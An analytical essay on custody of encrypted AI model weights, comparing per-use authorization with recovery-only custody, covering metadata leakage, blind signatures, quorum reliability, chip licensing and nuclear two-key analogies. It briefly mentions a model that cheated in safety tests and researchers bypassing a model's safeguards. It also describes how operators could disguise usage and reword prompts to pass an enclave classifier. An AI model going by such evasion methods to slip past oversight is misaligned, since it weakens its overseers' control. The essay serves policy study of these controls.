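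Aarne and Petrie suggest that some military data centres could have no network connection and release only minimal statements of compliance. That could work for an agreement that checks past conduct, but per-use authorization also requires sending approvals into the site. A courier would have to take in the custodians' challenge, bring out the attestation and then take in the encrypted key. Harack and colleagues are unsure how outsiders could reliably monitor such a site, because monitoring requires information to leave the site.

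Custodians need logs to enforce limits and investigate suspected violations. But several years of requests also record the operator's activities, and a spy who broke into one custodian's office could get the whole record. To reduce this danger, the operator could keep the detailed log and send the custodians only a fingerprint of each entry, computed from the entry and a secret random number so that nobody can test guesses about the contents. In a dispute, the operator would reveal the entry and the random number, and the custodians would check that they matched the fingerprint. Harack and colleagues propose a similar method for data passing through a data centre's network.

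### What a request discloses

Even if the custodians never see a prompt or an answer, a request may include all of the following details.

| Detail | What a custodian might infer |
|---|---|
| Time | Working hours, holidays and busy periods |
| Model | Which abilities the operator needs |
| Site | Which organisation is making the request |
| Number of chips | The scale of the work |
| Duration | Whether the work is a brief task or a long project |
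| Urgency | Whether the operator faces a deadline |
| Stated purpose | What the operator wants the custodians to believe |

The stated purpose is the easiest detail to falsify, because the operator chooses the words. The number of chips is harder to falsify if each chip must provide attestation. A custodian can infer much more from several details together than from any one of them, and can learn what is normal for the operator from a long record of requests.

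Suppose the operator has 20 enclaves, each restarting about every ten days. If every restart needs an approval, the custodians receive an average of two requests a day. After a few months they know the pattern, including the quiet weekends. Then one night they receive fourteen urgent requests from a single site, all for a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software. Only a custodian that knows the usual pattern would have reason to find fourteen requests strange. It would suspect that something had changed, especially if its government had also noticed unusual troop movements.

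The surge could still have a harmless cause. A power failure might have forced the site to reload its enclaves, or the operator might be fixing a fault in its own networks. The custodian has to judge how much more common such surges are before an operation than at other times.

### How much a surge reveals

As an illustration, suppose the chance that the operator is preparing a secret operation in any given week is 2 per cent. Suppose also that requests surge in 60 per cent of weeks with such preparation and in 5 per cent of other weeks.

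Of 1,000 weeks, 20 would involve preparation. Requests would surge in 12 of those 20 weeks and in 49 of the other 980, so 12 of the 61 weeks with a surge would involve preparation. One surge therefore raises the probability of preparation from 2 per cent to about 20 per cent.

The calculation for a second surge is easier with odds. The odds of preparation start at 1 to 49. A surge is 12 times as likely during preparation as at other times, so the first surge multiplies the odds by 12, giving 12 to 49. A second, independent surge multiplies them by 12 again, giving 144 to 49, or a probability of about 75 per cent.

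"Independent" means that one surge does not make the other more or less likely, apart from what both indicate about an operation. Real surges rarely meet this condition. A faulty update can make enclaves restart two weeks in a row, and one power failure can affect two sites. Two custodians who each report a surge may have counted the same requests.

Suppose the cause of a surge often persists, so that a second surge follows the first in 80 per cent of cases with preparation and 50 per cent of cases without it. The second surge then multiplies the odds of preparation by only 1.6, and the probability rises to about 28 per cent. A government that mistakenly treated the surges as independent evidence would put the probability at 75 per cent.

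### Evidence from communications metadata

Metadata is the details of a message or call other than its content, such as its time, length and participants. According to *Machine Learning Against Terrorism*, machine learning can find patterns in metadata that reveal sensitive content, so advocates of mass surveillance are at least partly wrong to argue that collecting only metadata is less invasive.

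*Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell, 2016) studied crowdsourced telephone records. The researchers found it trivial to identify the people the records belonged to, and could infer sensitive information about them. Examples include a relapse of multiple sclerosis, an abortion and an attempt to buy an automatic rifle (MindBlog, 2016). The researchers warned that their dataset was small and unrepresentative (quoted in Boing Boing, 2016).

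Telephone records also reveal more than a custodian's records in one respect, because they show whom a person called. A call to a heart clinic suggests a heart problem, whereas every request for a model key goes to the same custodians. The telephone study therefore supports the claim that metadata can expose secrets, but it does not show how accurately a custodian could identify a military operation.

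In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to identify the topic of a conversation with a language model from encrypted internet traffic, using only the sizes and timing of the packets that carried the answer. Across 28 models, they often scored above 98 per cent on a standard measure of classification. For many models, they could identify 5 to 20 per cent of the conversations on a sensitive topic such as money laundering without wrongly flagging any others.

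A custodian that approves one loading of the weights does not see when the answers arrive, so this attack would not work on its records. The risk is greater if custodians approve each query, or if a monitored site computes one layer of the model for every word fragment, because either arrangement could give custodians a detailed record of timing even though the text remained encrypted.

### Disguising the pattern

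The operator could send the same number of requests every day, whatever its needs. To hide a possible surge to fourteen, the operator in the example would have to request fourteen loadings a day instead of its usual average of two. The custodians would then learn nothing from the count, but they would have to allow seven times the operator's normal use, and the operator could turn the twelve dummy requests into real runs whenever it liked.

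Occasional false surges need fewer spare approvals. If they raised the share of ordinary weeks with a surge from 5 to 30 per cent, and the share during preparation stayed at 60 per cent, one surge would raise a custodian's estimate of the chance of an operation only from 2 to about 4 per cent. The dummy requests must look genuine, so if approval requires attestation from a particular number of chips, the operator has to take that many chips away from other work.

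The operator can batch its requests, collecting them and sending them together. A daily batch hides the hour of each request but not the day's total, and urgent work may have to wait for the next batch. A weekly batch hides more but causes longer delays. The operator can also send requests from all its sites through one office, which hides the site as long as the attestation doesn't identify the site. Some attestation methods let a chip prove that it belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is, but custodians may then find it harder to identify and exclude a compromised chip.

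McDonald and Bar Or tested three similar defences against their own attack. They added random amounts of data to packets, sent several word fragments at a time, and injected extra packets. Each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it completely.

Custodians would also see less if fewer uses needed their approval. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of AI chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller activities. A similar exemption from per-use authorization would hide many sensitive requests from custodians, but a restricted model might do serious harm on far fewer chips.

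### Approving a request without seeing it

Cryptography can hide the contents of a request from the custodian who approves it. In 1982 the cryptographer David Chaum proposed blind signatures for electronic money that a bank could not trace. He compared them to signing the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the document inside, which the signer never sees.

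As an example with small numbers, suppose a custodian signs a number by raising it to the power of 7 and taking the remainder after division by 33. Only the custodian knows how to do this, but anyone can check the signature by cubing it and again taking the remainder.

The operator wants a signature on the serial number 17 without revealing it. It picks a random number, 2, cubes it to get 8, and multiplies 17 by 8 to get 136, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. The custodian signs the 4 by calculating 4⁷, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33. The operator divides 16 by its random number to get 8. This is a valid signature on 17 because 8³ is 512, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 33. The custodian saw only the 4 and the 16, so it cannot recognise the 17 or the 8 later.

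The same method can produce anonymous tokens. The custodians could sign 60 at the start of the month, and the enclave would accept each one for a single loading of the weights. The custodians would know the monthly limit but not when the operator used each token. They cannot read what they sign, so any conditions on a token have to depend on which signing key they use. A separate key for December, for example, would make that month's tokens expire together.

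The system must still prevent the operator from using a token twice. If the custodians keep the list of used serial numbers, they again learn when the operator uses each token. If the enclaves keep the list, they need a shared record that the operator cannot reset.

Anonymity also requires many users. Privacy Pass, which gives web users tokens to show that they have already passed a check, hides each user among many others. Custodians who serve only one state would always know that a token came from that state, though they might not know which of its sites had used it.

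An oblivious key service helps unlock a key without learning which one. In the earlier threshold-decryption example, the enclave sent the custodians the number 64, and they used their shares of the secret 7 to turn it into 34, the number that unscrambled the model key. A custodian that recognised 64 would know which model the operator wanted.

To hide this, the enclave can pick a random number such as 3 and send 64³, which is 9 modulo 103. The custodians' combined answer is 9⁷, or 61. The enclave raises 61 to the sixth power and gets the same 34 as before. This works because raising a number to the power of 3 and then 6 raises it to the power of 18, which leaves it unchanged because powers in this example repeat every 17 steps. The enclave would use a different random number next time, so the custodians could not tell whether it was opening the same key.

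The custodians also could not tell whether a request labeled as being for a harmless medical model was really for the most dangerous model they protected. Using a different secret for each model would prevent this substitution but would reveal which model the operator was using.

### Quotas and judgement

A custodian that cannot read requests can still count them. It can issue 60 tokens and refuse a 61st, which would be enough for an agreement that limits only the amount of use. But it cannot tell whether the operator is using those 60 loadings to forecast the weather or plan an attack.

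Each detail the operator reveals lets the custodians enforce another rule, but may also give a rival useful intelligence. If they know which model the operator is running, they can ban particular models. If they know the site, they can confine the model to declared data centres. To judge how the model is used, they would need the prompts and answers, and perhaps the plans of the people asking. An operator that used the model for defence would then be revealing the information it most wanted to protect.

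This conflict remains even if nobody steals a key and every custodian follows the rules, because a loyal official who approves a request still knows about it afterward. Adding custodians to the quorum sends the request to more offices, any of which might leak it.

### Checks inside the enclave

Software inside the enclave could read prompts and answers that the custodians cannot see. A classifier there could block forbidden ones and send the custodians only its result. The custodians could then enforce rules about use without learning the operator's questions.

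Such checks work best when a program has one narrow purpose, as in the enclave trial with the UK AI Safety Institute. Beers and Toner describe another project, in which researchers studied recommendation data from the French video platform Dailymotion without seeing the data. Dailymotion gave them made-up data to develop their code. It understood what it was approving because it reviewed the code, and the researchers' explanation of what they wanted to find out, before allowing the code to run.

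A state could use a restricted model in the same way for some tasks. For example, custodians might approve a program that searches hospital records for signs of an epidemic and can return nothing else. The state would keep the records secret, and the custodians would know what the program was for. But a general assistant runs the same program whatever the user asks, so custodians could not tell from its code what it was being used for.

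Reading the prompts may not reveal what the model is being used for either. Aarne and Petrie doubt that an AI chip could reliably tell whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs. A classifier that reads text has more information, but the operator can call an attack a training exercise or divide it into harmless-looking tasks. Baker and colleagues also point out that even if states can verify a technical rule perfectly, they still have to show separately that it achieves the policy's aim.

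The checks can also be used for spying. Harack and colleagues give the example of a secret test of whether a model can recognise a particular camouflage pattern. The result might reveal a weakness in the operator's forces. If a custodian could keep choosing new tests and see each result, 20 yes-or-no answers could distinguish more than a million possibilities.

Both sides could reduce this danger by approving the rules in advance and giving the custodians one result a month instead of one per query. The monthly result would arrive too late to stop a run, so the enclave would have to block forbidden requests. But an operator with a copy of the classifier can try different wordings until one passes. Keeping the rules secret would make evasion harder, though it would also leave the operator unsure what the rules checked for.

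Human assessors could examine cases that the software cannot resolve. Harack and colleagues describe a neutral data centre where assessors would see only material the operator agreed to show them, and could report only a single yes or no for each judgement. Afterwards, they might be barred for some years from working for any state or major AI company. In extreme cases, they might have to live for years at an isolated site, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations. Assessors might settle an occasional dispute, but they could not review every run.

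Enclave checks therefore reduce the conflict for narrow programs and for content that is clearly forbidden. They help much less when the same words could serve a permitted or a prohibited purpose, as is the case with many of a state's most sensitive questions. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, might eventually replace some of these checks. Harack and colleagues consider them impractical at scale for now, and a proof that the operator followed a rule would still be useful only if the rule were a good one.

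### What recovery custodians learn

In normal times, recovery-only custodians know little more than that the operator has a model worth backing up. They prove from time to time that they still have their shares, but this reveals nothing about the operator's work. If the operator makes new backups with a public recovery key, it doesn't have to tell the custodians about them. If it instead deposits each backup with the custodians, they can count the new model keys and perhaps guess how often it retrains the model.

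A recovery request reveals much more. It shows that the operator has lost access to its working key and may be unable to reload the model. The agreed procedure also identifies the failed HSM and its replacement. A rival's custodian would learn all this when the operator was most vulnerable, perhaps after an attack or a fire.

The operator can make such requests rarer by keeping the key in several HSMs at different sites. It can also hide real requests among rehearsals. With two rehearsals a year and one real failure a decade, only one request in 21 would be real. For this to work, the custodians would have to receive the same paperwork each time, and only a neutral inspector could know whether an HSM had really failed. The custodians would have to trust the inspector, because the details they might demand would reveal whether the failure was real. After each rehearsal that uses the real shares,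 the operator should replace the keys, as it would after a real recovery.

### Visibility as reassurance

The operator may sometimes benefit from being watched. Harack and colleagues list three purposes of verification: detecting violations, deterring them, and letting compliant states show openly and continuously that they comply. A rival that knows nothing about how a state uses its model may assume the worst and prepare for it.

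With the earlier figures, a week without a surge lowers the probability of an operation from 2 per cent to about 0.9 per cent. Good records can also make a warning more believable. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state could use verifiable records to show other states that a model had tried to cheat in its safety tests. Without them, the other states might suspect that the warning was a trick to slow them down.

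But a quiet week is reassuring only if the operator would find it hard to prepare without causing a surge in requests. If it can run an unencrypted copy elsewhere, or spread its preparations over several months of normal use, the custodians may see the same pattern whether or not it is planning anything. A calm record also becomes weaker evidence as the operator gets better at disguising its requests.

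Visible surges can also alarm a rival. In the example, about four out of five surges have nothing to do with an operation, but the rival might put its forces on alert after any of them. The operator might then do the same, and each side would have real military movements to worry about.

States could reveal less and still get some of the reassurance by sharing monthly totals instead of individual requests. A total published weeks later could show that use had stayed within the agreed limit without revealing which site was busy on a particular night. This would help rivals who fear a gradual build-up more than those who fear a sudden attack, because warning of an attack requires detailed records within hours. An operator has more reason to keep those records secret than any others.

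## Whether the model can be used in a crisis

An operator might be unable to use a restricted model in a crisis because it can't reach the custodians, because they refuse, or because a disaster has destroyed the operator's own key. The two arrangements protect the operator against different failures.

| What goes wrong | Recovery-only custody | Per-use authorization |
|---|---|---|
| The operator can't reach the custodians | The model keeps running | The model stops when the last approval expires |
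| The custodians refuse | The model keeps running | The model stops when the last approval expires |
| A disaster destroys the machine holding the key | A quorum can restore the key | A quorum can release the key to another enclave, if the custodians hold it |

When an approval doesn't arrive, the operator may not know whether the custodian is unreachable or has refused. A custodian that wanted to refuse without taking the blame could say that its network had failed. A second cable or a satellite link can replace a broken connection, but it doesn't help if the custodian has refused.

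Losing key shares is more serious if per-use custodians hold the only model key. With a 6-of-9 quorum, if four custodians permanently lost their shares, nobody could decrypt the model again. Under recovery-only custody, the operator would still have its working key and could issue new shares.

### The chance of reaching a quorum

Suppose that each of n custodians has the same probability p of approving a request in time, and that no custodian's response affects another's. The probability that at least t of them approve is the sum, for every k from t to n, of

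C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here k is the number of custodians who approve. The powers give the probability that one particular group of k custodians approves and all the others do not. C(n, k) is the number of possible groups of that size. For example, nine custodians can form 84 groups of six.

With a 6-of-9 quorum and p = 0.6, the operator gets its quorum about 48 per cent of the time. This is the sum of the chances of exactly six approvals (25.08 per cent), seven (16.12 per cent), eight (6.05 per cent) and nine (1.01 per cent). With p = 0.95, the operator gets its quorum about 99.94 per cent of the time. The table also shows other thresholds for nine custodians.

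| Chance that each custodian approves in time | 5-of-9 | 6-of-9 | 9-of-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.997% | 99.94% | 63% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 39% |
| 80% | 98% | 91% | 13% |
| 60% | 73% | 48% | 1% |

All these inputs are illustrative, because there are no custodians of this kind whose responses anyone could measure. The right value of p also depends on the deadline. A custodian might answer 95 per cent of requests within a day but only 60 per cent within ten minutes at night. The same nine custodians could then be almost perfectly reliable for planned work but fail more than half the time in an emergency.

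Lowering the threshold from six to five raises the chance of a quorum in the worst case from 48 to 73 per cent, but it also allows five conspirators to approve a forbidden run. Requiring all nine custodians is impractical even in calm conditions, because more than a third of requests would fail if each custodian approved 95 per cent of the time.

### Custodians who fail together

The formula underestimates how often the quorum will be missing when one event can make several custodians unavailable. Suppose that each of the nine is still available 95 per cent of the time, but they all depend on one network and are missing only when it fails. The quorum is then missing 5 per cent of the time instead of 0.064 per cent, or almost 80 times as often.

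Custodians in different countries may still depend on the same undersea cable, cloud company or contractor that checks attestations. A separate connection for each custodian would help, as long as the connections did not all pass through the same building on the operator's side.

Alliances have a similar effect on refusals. Suppose four of the nine custodians come from allied states and each approves 80 per cent of requests, while the other five each approve 95 per cent. If all nine decide independently, the operator gets the six approvals it needs about 98.9 per cent of the time. If the four allies always act together, this falls to about 80 per cent, because the other five can't form a quorum without them.

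A crisis can also increase the operator's need for approvals while making them harder to get. A power failure might cut off some custodians on the same night that it forces the operator to restart its enclaves. A war might close airports, as the pandemic did before ICANN's ceremony in April 2020, and turn friendly governments against the operator. Response rates from quiet years are therefore weak evidence of how many custodians would answer in a war.

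### The risk under recovery-only custody

Under recovery-only custody, the operator loses access to the model only if it loses its key and the quorum is also missing. Suppose a crisis has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the key. If the chance of a missing quorum is 52 per cent, as in the worst case above, the chance of losing access is 0.01 × 0.52, or about 0.5 per cent. Under per-use authorization, an operator that needed a new approval in the same crisis would have a 52 per cent chance of not getting it, about a hundred times as high.

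Multiplying the two figures assumes that key loss and missing custodians are unrelated. They might not be, because an enemy that bombed the operator's HSM would probably also attack its communications. But even if the custodians were always missing, the chance of failure could not exceed the 1 per cent chance of losing the key.

Recovery might also take days, even with a full quorum, because of the inspection and identity checks. An operator that needs an answer within the hour should treat the whole 1 per cent as a failure. For that kind of emergency, a second HSM at another site would help much more than additional custodians.

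### The Anthropic suspension of June 2026

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released them three days earlier, on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of organisations working on cyber defence.

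At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

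The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In its order, the government expressed concern that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic objected that weaker models already on the market could find the same vulnerabilities.

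The order was a letter telling the company it needed an export licence. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, the department had previously held that using software remotely was not an export. One customer with employees in Canada asked a court to overturn the order.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, a second letter removed the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It also let foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic use the model. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. At that point, Anthropic was still working with the government to give more of its American and foreign partners access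 to Mythos 5.

Foreign governments objected mainly to losing access without warning. President Macron of France welcomed American recognition that such models could be dangerous but called the order "strictly nationalist", Newsday (2026) reported from that week's G7 summit. He promised more money for French AI in case international cooperation broke down. A European Commission spokesman complained that a trusted partner should not face such treatment (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). The order came just as the Commission was preparing to join an American alliance on supply chains for AI chips.

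The suspension was a legal order and did not involve key custody. Anthropic had the weights and could physically have kept running them, so the episode is not evidence that custodians could stop an operator that wanted to disobey.

The episode is better evidence of what can happen to anyone who needs another party's permission. Users lost access within hours, had no say in the decision and waited more than two weeks for Fable 5 to return. The order concerned only foreigners, but American users lost access too because the company had no way to cut off foreigners alone. A per-use system could be more selective if its approvals identified particular sites or users.

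Having the computers at home would not have helped the foreign users. *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, points out that hosting data and computing power in France might strengthen the country's negotiating position but could not prevent the United States from cutting off an American service. An operator under per-use authorization would be in a similar position if the encrypted weights and chips were in its own country but most of the custodians were abroad.

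People who expect such interruptions look for alternatives. Five US senators warned in a letter of 3 August that customers would plan around the uncertainty and that allies might doubt whether American systems would be available when needed (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, predicts that more countries will build their own models or rely on models with published weights. The operator of a restricted model could do something more dangerous and hide an unencrypted copy before the agreement begins.

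### The two keys of the Thor missiles

Governments have dealt with the problem of permission in a crisis for much longer with nuclear weapons. Political leaders want the weapons always to work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and never to work otherwise. War on the Rocks credits Peter Feaver with naming this the "always/never" dilemma. The two demands conflict because each added check against unauthorised use can also fail and block a genuine order. In a passage in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Scott Sagan writes that American commanders had "been asked to do the impossible".

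Between 1959 and 1963, Britain and the United States divided control of 60 Thor nuclear missiles stationed in England. British crews operated the missiles, and American officers had custody of the warheads. The two governments' *Procedures for the Committing to the Attack of Nuclear Retaliatory Forces* (1958) required the President and the Prime Minister to decide on a launch jointly, by speaking to each other personally.

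*The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) explains how the launch procedure enforced this agreement. Each government sent its orders through its own chain of command. At the launch site, a British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead. This was a 2-of-2 quorum, so either government could block a launch by doing nothing.

The original plan was to store the warheads away from the missiles and fit them when a crisis developed. Preparing a missile would have taken 57 hours if its warhead was at the Lakenheath air base, or 24 hours if it was at one of the main missile bases. With the warhead already fitted, a missile could be ready in 15 minutes. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, and officials concluded that missiles without fitted warheads would be "largely valueless". In May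 1960 it was decided to fit the warheads.

Fitting the warheads to the missiles made American custody much weaker. The Pentagon had assured Congress that it would keep the two separate. With the warheads fitted, an adviser told the US Secretary of State, the only real control was possession of one of the firing keys. In 1960 a British officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway. The manufacturer and the US Air Force corrected the fault in all the missiles, but one launch officer later recalled that finding ways round the two keys was "a game we all played".

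Operators of a restricted model would face similar pressure. If the custodians release the key beforehand, the weights are already in the enclave's memory when the crisis starts, which saves time just as fitting the warhead in advance does. From then on, the custodians' control depends on one piece of equipment that the operator holds.

Some preparation can save time without weakening the veto. A Thor crew could raise and fuel the missile, then hold it two minutes from launch while waiting for authenticated orders. Under the American procedures of 1958, bombers could take off on warning of an attack but could not pass a certain line without further instructions. An operator could similarly start its enclaves and load the encrypted files while the custodians decide, leaving only a fresh attestation and the key release.

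Sir Kenneth Cross, who led Bomber Command and the Thor missile force, recalled that during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 he repeatedly telephoned the British Air Ministry and the US Strategic Air Command, and that nobody answered until the crisis was over. He suspected that the silence was deliberate. One of his senior officers said instead that Cross was in continuous contact with both. If Cross was right, two offices on different continents stopped answering in the same week, which would be very unlikely if their failures were independent.

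### Coded locks and British submarines

A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. The crew can't arm the weapon until someone else supplies the code, which makes it much harder for a thief or a crew acting on its own to use it. The Thor missiles never had these locks. Twigge and Scott think it possible that British crews could have armed a missile without American consent. The Americans could hardly have launched one without the British, because only one American took part in each launch.

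A coded lock is per-use authorization under the silent-custodian test, because the crew can't use the weapon if the people who hold the code are dead or out of reach. An enemy could therefore disable a whole force by destroying a headquarters, unless several others also had the code.

British missile submarines avoid this danger because they don't need a code from ashore to launch. According to UK Defence Journal, a commander with the crew's support can launch the Trident missiles without one, and only military discipline prevents an unauthorised launch. But only the Prime Minister can authorise firing, and the commander must confirm that the order is authentic, as the defence minister Heappey (2020) told Parliament in *Nuclear Submarines*.

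Britain also tries to keep the submarines in contact. Gower (2020), a retired rear admiral who was responsible for nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, describes multiple radio paths and frequencies, with fallback systems. These make an order more likely to arrive, and because there is no lock, a broken link can't disable the missiles.

The British submarines resemble recovery-only custody, because the operator can act without outsiders and only its own rules restrain it. A government may accept this arrangement for its own officers, whom it selects and trains. It has much less reason to accept the same arrangement from a rival state, whose officers would be following orders if they broke the agreement.

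The comparison has limits. Nuclear deterrence depends on convincing an enemy that retaliation will follow even a surprise attack, which makes "always" unusually important. Only a state whose defence relies on a restricted model needs similar certainty that it can use the model. Custodians of a model in daily use also get regular practice, whereas the Thor crews could rehearse a launch but the two governments never had to carry out a real one.

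### When delay is dangerous

Delay is dangerous when approval takes longer than the time available to respond. An operator could compare these two times for each kind of emergency, as British officials did with the 57-hour plan for Thor. An approval that takes a day might be acceptable for tracking an epidemic over several weeks but useless for stopping an attack spreading through hospital computers.

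The harm from delay also depends on what other models the operator can use. In their August letter, the senators described a company that was investigating a breach of its network by OpenAI's models the month before. American models refused so many of its requests that it had to rely on a Chinese model. The refusals came from the models' safeguards, not from keys, but they show how a rule against helping attackers can also stop a victim from investigating an attack. The company could continue because it had another model. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, Anthropic itself provides a weaker substitute by sending the request to an older model.

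For other uses, the restriction is meant to cause delay. States might restrict a model because it could plan a cyberattack or help design a weapon faster than other governments could respond. A two-day wait would give those governments time to discover that a warning was false or to ask the operator what it intended. Arceneaux argues that it is dangerous for command systems to give lower-level commanders the ability to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis. Similarly, giving an operator months of approvals as soon as tension rises could be risky because the custodians would lose their power to refuse when it mattered most.

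Custodians often can't tell whether a request is defensive or offensive. After an attack on its power grid, a state might ask to use the model to search for software weaknesses, either to repair its own systems or to retaliate. The damage may spread while the custodians wait for proof of its intentions, but if they approve at once, they may help it retaliate.

The agreement therefore has to specify what happens when the custodians don't answer. Under per-use authorization, the model can't run without their answer, which gives an enemy a reason to cut the operator's cable. An emergency override that treated silence as consent would remove that reason, but the operator could then cut its own cable to obtain consent.

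## Arrangements between the two

Custodians can let an operator work without them for a while and still keep the power to stop the operator later. Most such designs give the operator advance permission that expires.

### Offline licensing

In January 2024, two research reports proposed AI chips that would stop working without a current digital licence. One, from RAND, called this offline licensing. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, turned the proposal into a detailed design that the United States could use to enforce its limits on chip sales.

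In this design, a licence is a small file, signed by a regulator, that names one chip and allows it a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The chip checks the signature, records the serial number so that nobody can use the licence twice, and counts down the cycles. When the count reaches zero, the chip looks for another licence in its memory and stops computing if it finds none. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about six days at two billion cycles a second.

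The chip needs no connection to the regulator. The owner of an isolated data centre could email a list of its chips and carry the licences in by hand. Scher and Thiergart suggest delivering the licences on a physical drive.

Petrie thought manufacturers might add licensing to existing chips within a year by updating their firmware, although an attacker with physical access and the right equipment could defeat it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposed stronger hardware for future chips. Thousands of tiny locks would each control an essential part of the chip's work and check separately for a licence. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging nearby circuits. Ten thousand locks would take up less than 1 per cent of a chip like NVIDIA's H100.

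The 2025 reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which propose AI chips with a supervising processor, give licences a wider role. Petrie and colleagues call an expiring licence the only reliable remote off-switch, because a chip's owner can block a stop signal. They suggest that a licence could cover one action, such as a very large training run, and could require signatures from several governments. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that a treaty body issue the licences, so that withholding renewals would pause AI development in many countries at once.

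### Licensing a chip or a model

A chip licence applies to a machine, whatever program the machine runs. If custodians refuse to renew the licence, they also stop any weather forecasting or medical research on the same chips. They cannot stop a copy of the model from running on older or smuggled chips that need no licence.

A model licence controls one set of encrypted weights. The enclave may load them only while the licence is valid, but the operator can use its chips for anything else. The Weight Custody Manifest works this way, because its software must wipe the key if a renewal does not arrive. But if the weights leak unencrypted, they will run on any chip.

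The two kinds of licence can also expire differently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such controls, describes a RAND scheme in which a chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires. An operator with 10,000 chips would still have the computing power of 100. That would severely slow the training of a new leading model but might be enough to run an existing one, so the expiry of a licence meant to restrict a model should stop the model completely.

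*Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* (2025) applies licensing to parts of a model. An adapter is a small add-on that gives a language model specialist knowledge. Its owner leases it to others inside an enclave and can withdraw it by sending a signed request. The enclave then erases the adapter and returns a final attestation. Because an operator could block this request too, the lease must also expire.

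### Licence length and outages

Suppose a model licence lasts L days and the operator renews it only when it expires. The custodians then become unreachable for D days, where D is less than L, and the outage is equally likely to begin at any point in the licence. The model stops only if the licence had less than D days left when the outage began, which has probability D/L. If the model stops, it stays stopped for D/2 days on average. The expected downtime per outage is therefore (D/L) × (D/2), or D²/(2L) days.

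With a 30-day licence and a 3-day outage, the chance of interruption is 10 per cent and the expected gap is 0.15 days, or 3.6 hours. The operator would hardly notice nine in ten such outages, but the rest would stop the model for about a day and a half on average. The trade-off for this reliability is that custodians who decide to stop the model may have to wait up to 30 days.

Suppose the operator renews early, replacing its licence with a new one of the same length whenever E days remain. An outage always begins with at least E days left on the licence, so it cannot interrupt the model if E is at least D. If E is smaller than D, the chance of interruption is (D − E)/(L − E) and the expected gap is (D − E)²/(2(L − E)). The table applies these formulas to a 3-day outage.

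| Licence | Renewal | Chance of interruption | Expected gap | Longest wait to stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | At expiry | 10% | 3.6 hours | 30 days |
| 30 days | 1 day early | 7% | 1.7 hours | 30 days |
| 30 days | 3 days early | 0 | 0 | 30 days |
| 7 days | At expiry | 43% | 15 hours | 7 days |
| 4 days | 3 days early | 0 | 0 | 4 days |

A 4-day licence renewed daily is better for both the operator and the custodians than a 30-day licence renewed at expiry. The operator can keep using the model through a 3-day outage, and the custodians can stop the model within four days. The arrangement needs 365 renewals a year instead of about 12, so software would have to grant them unless an official intervened. The requests arrive daily whatever the operator is doing, so their timing reveals little about its activity.

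Similar schedules already appear in work on commercial software. *A Hybrid Edge-Cloud Architecture for Low-Latency Entitlement Verification in Resource-Constrained Devices* (2026) proposes a 24-hour credential that a device starts to renew six hours before it expires, leaving time to restore a lost connection. For AI chips, Petrie's 2025 paper recommends licences that last days, so the parties have time to set up a satellite link or send a courier.

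No renewal schedule can make the custodians' wait for a refusal to take effect shorter than the outage the operator wants to survive. An enclave that keeps the model running through a three-day outage will also keep it running for three days after a refusal, because it receives no renewal in either case.

The formulas also assume that outages begin at random. An attacker who knew the expiry date could cut the cable an hour beforehand, and under the table's first schedule the model would then certainly stop for almost three days. Early renewal protects against this, but it also warns a dishonest operator of a refusal. If the licence had three days left, the operator could spend them trying to extract the weights from the enclave's memory. An honest operator could use the same time to make other plans, which Anthropic's customers could not do when they lost two models within hours in June 2026.

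### Prepaid use

A licence can expire after a set amount of use instead of on a set date. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, puts both limits in one signed licence. Officials set the budget online, through a slow process, and the chip counts each use locally, so no single use requires contacting the officials.

A budget limits how much an operator can do after the custodians turn against it, but it runs out fastest in a crisis. An amount meant for 30 days lasts three days if the operator's needs rise tenfold. A prudent operator would therefore save some of its allowance, which weakens the custodians' control. If it used half its budget each month for six months, it would have saved three months' full budget, which nobody could cancel.

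Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator could secretly build up such a reserve by leaving chips idle, and suggest requiring reports of use. Unused licences create the same problem in Petrie's 2024 design. Petrie suggests that regulators issue new licences only after the chip attests that it has used the old ones. An expiry date on every budget would be simpler, but it requires a clock that the operator cannot slow down.

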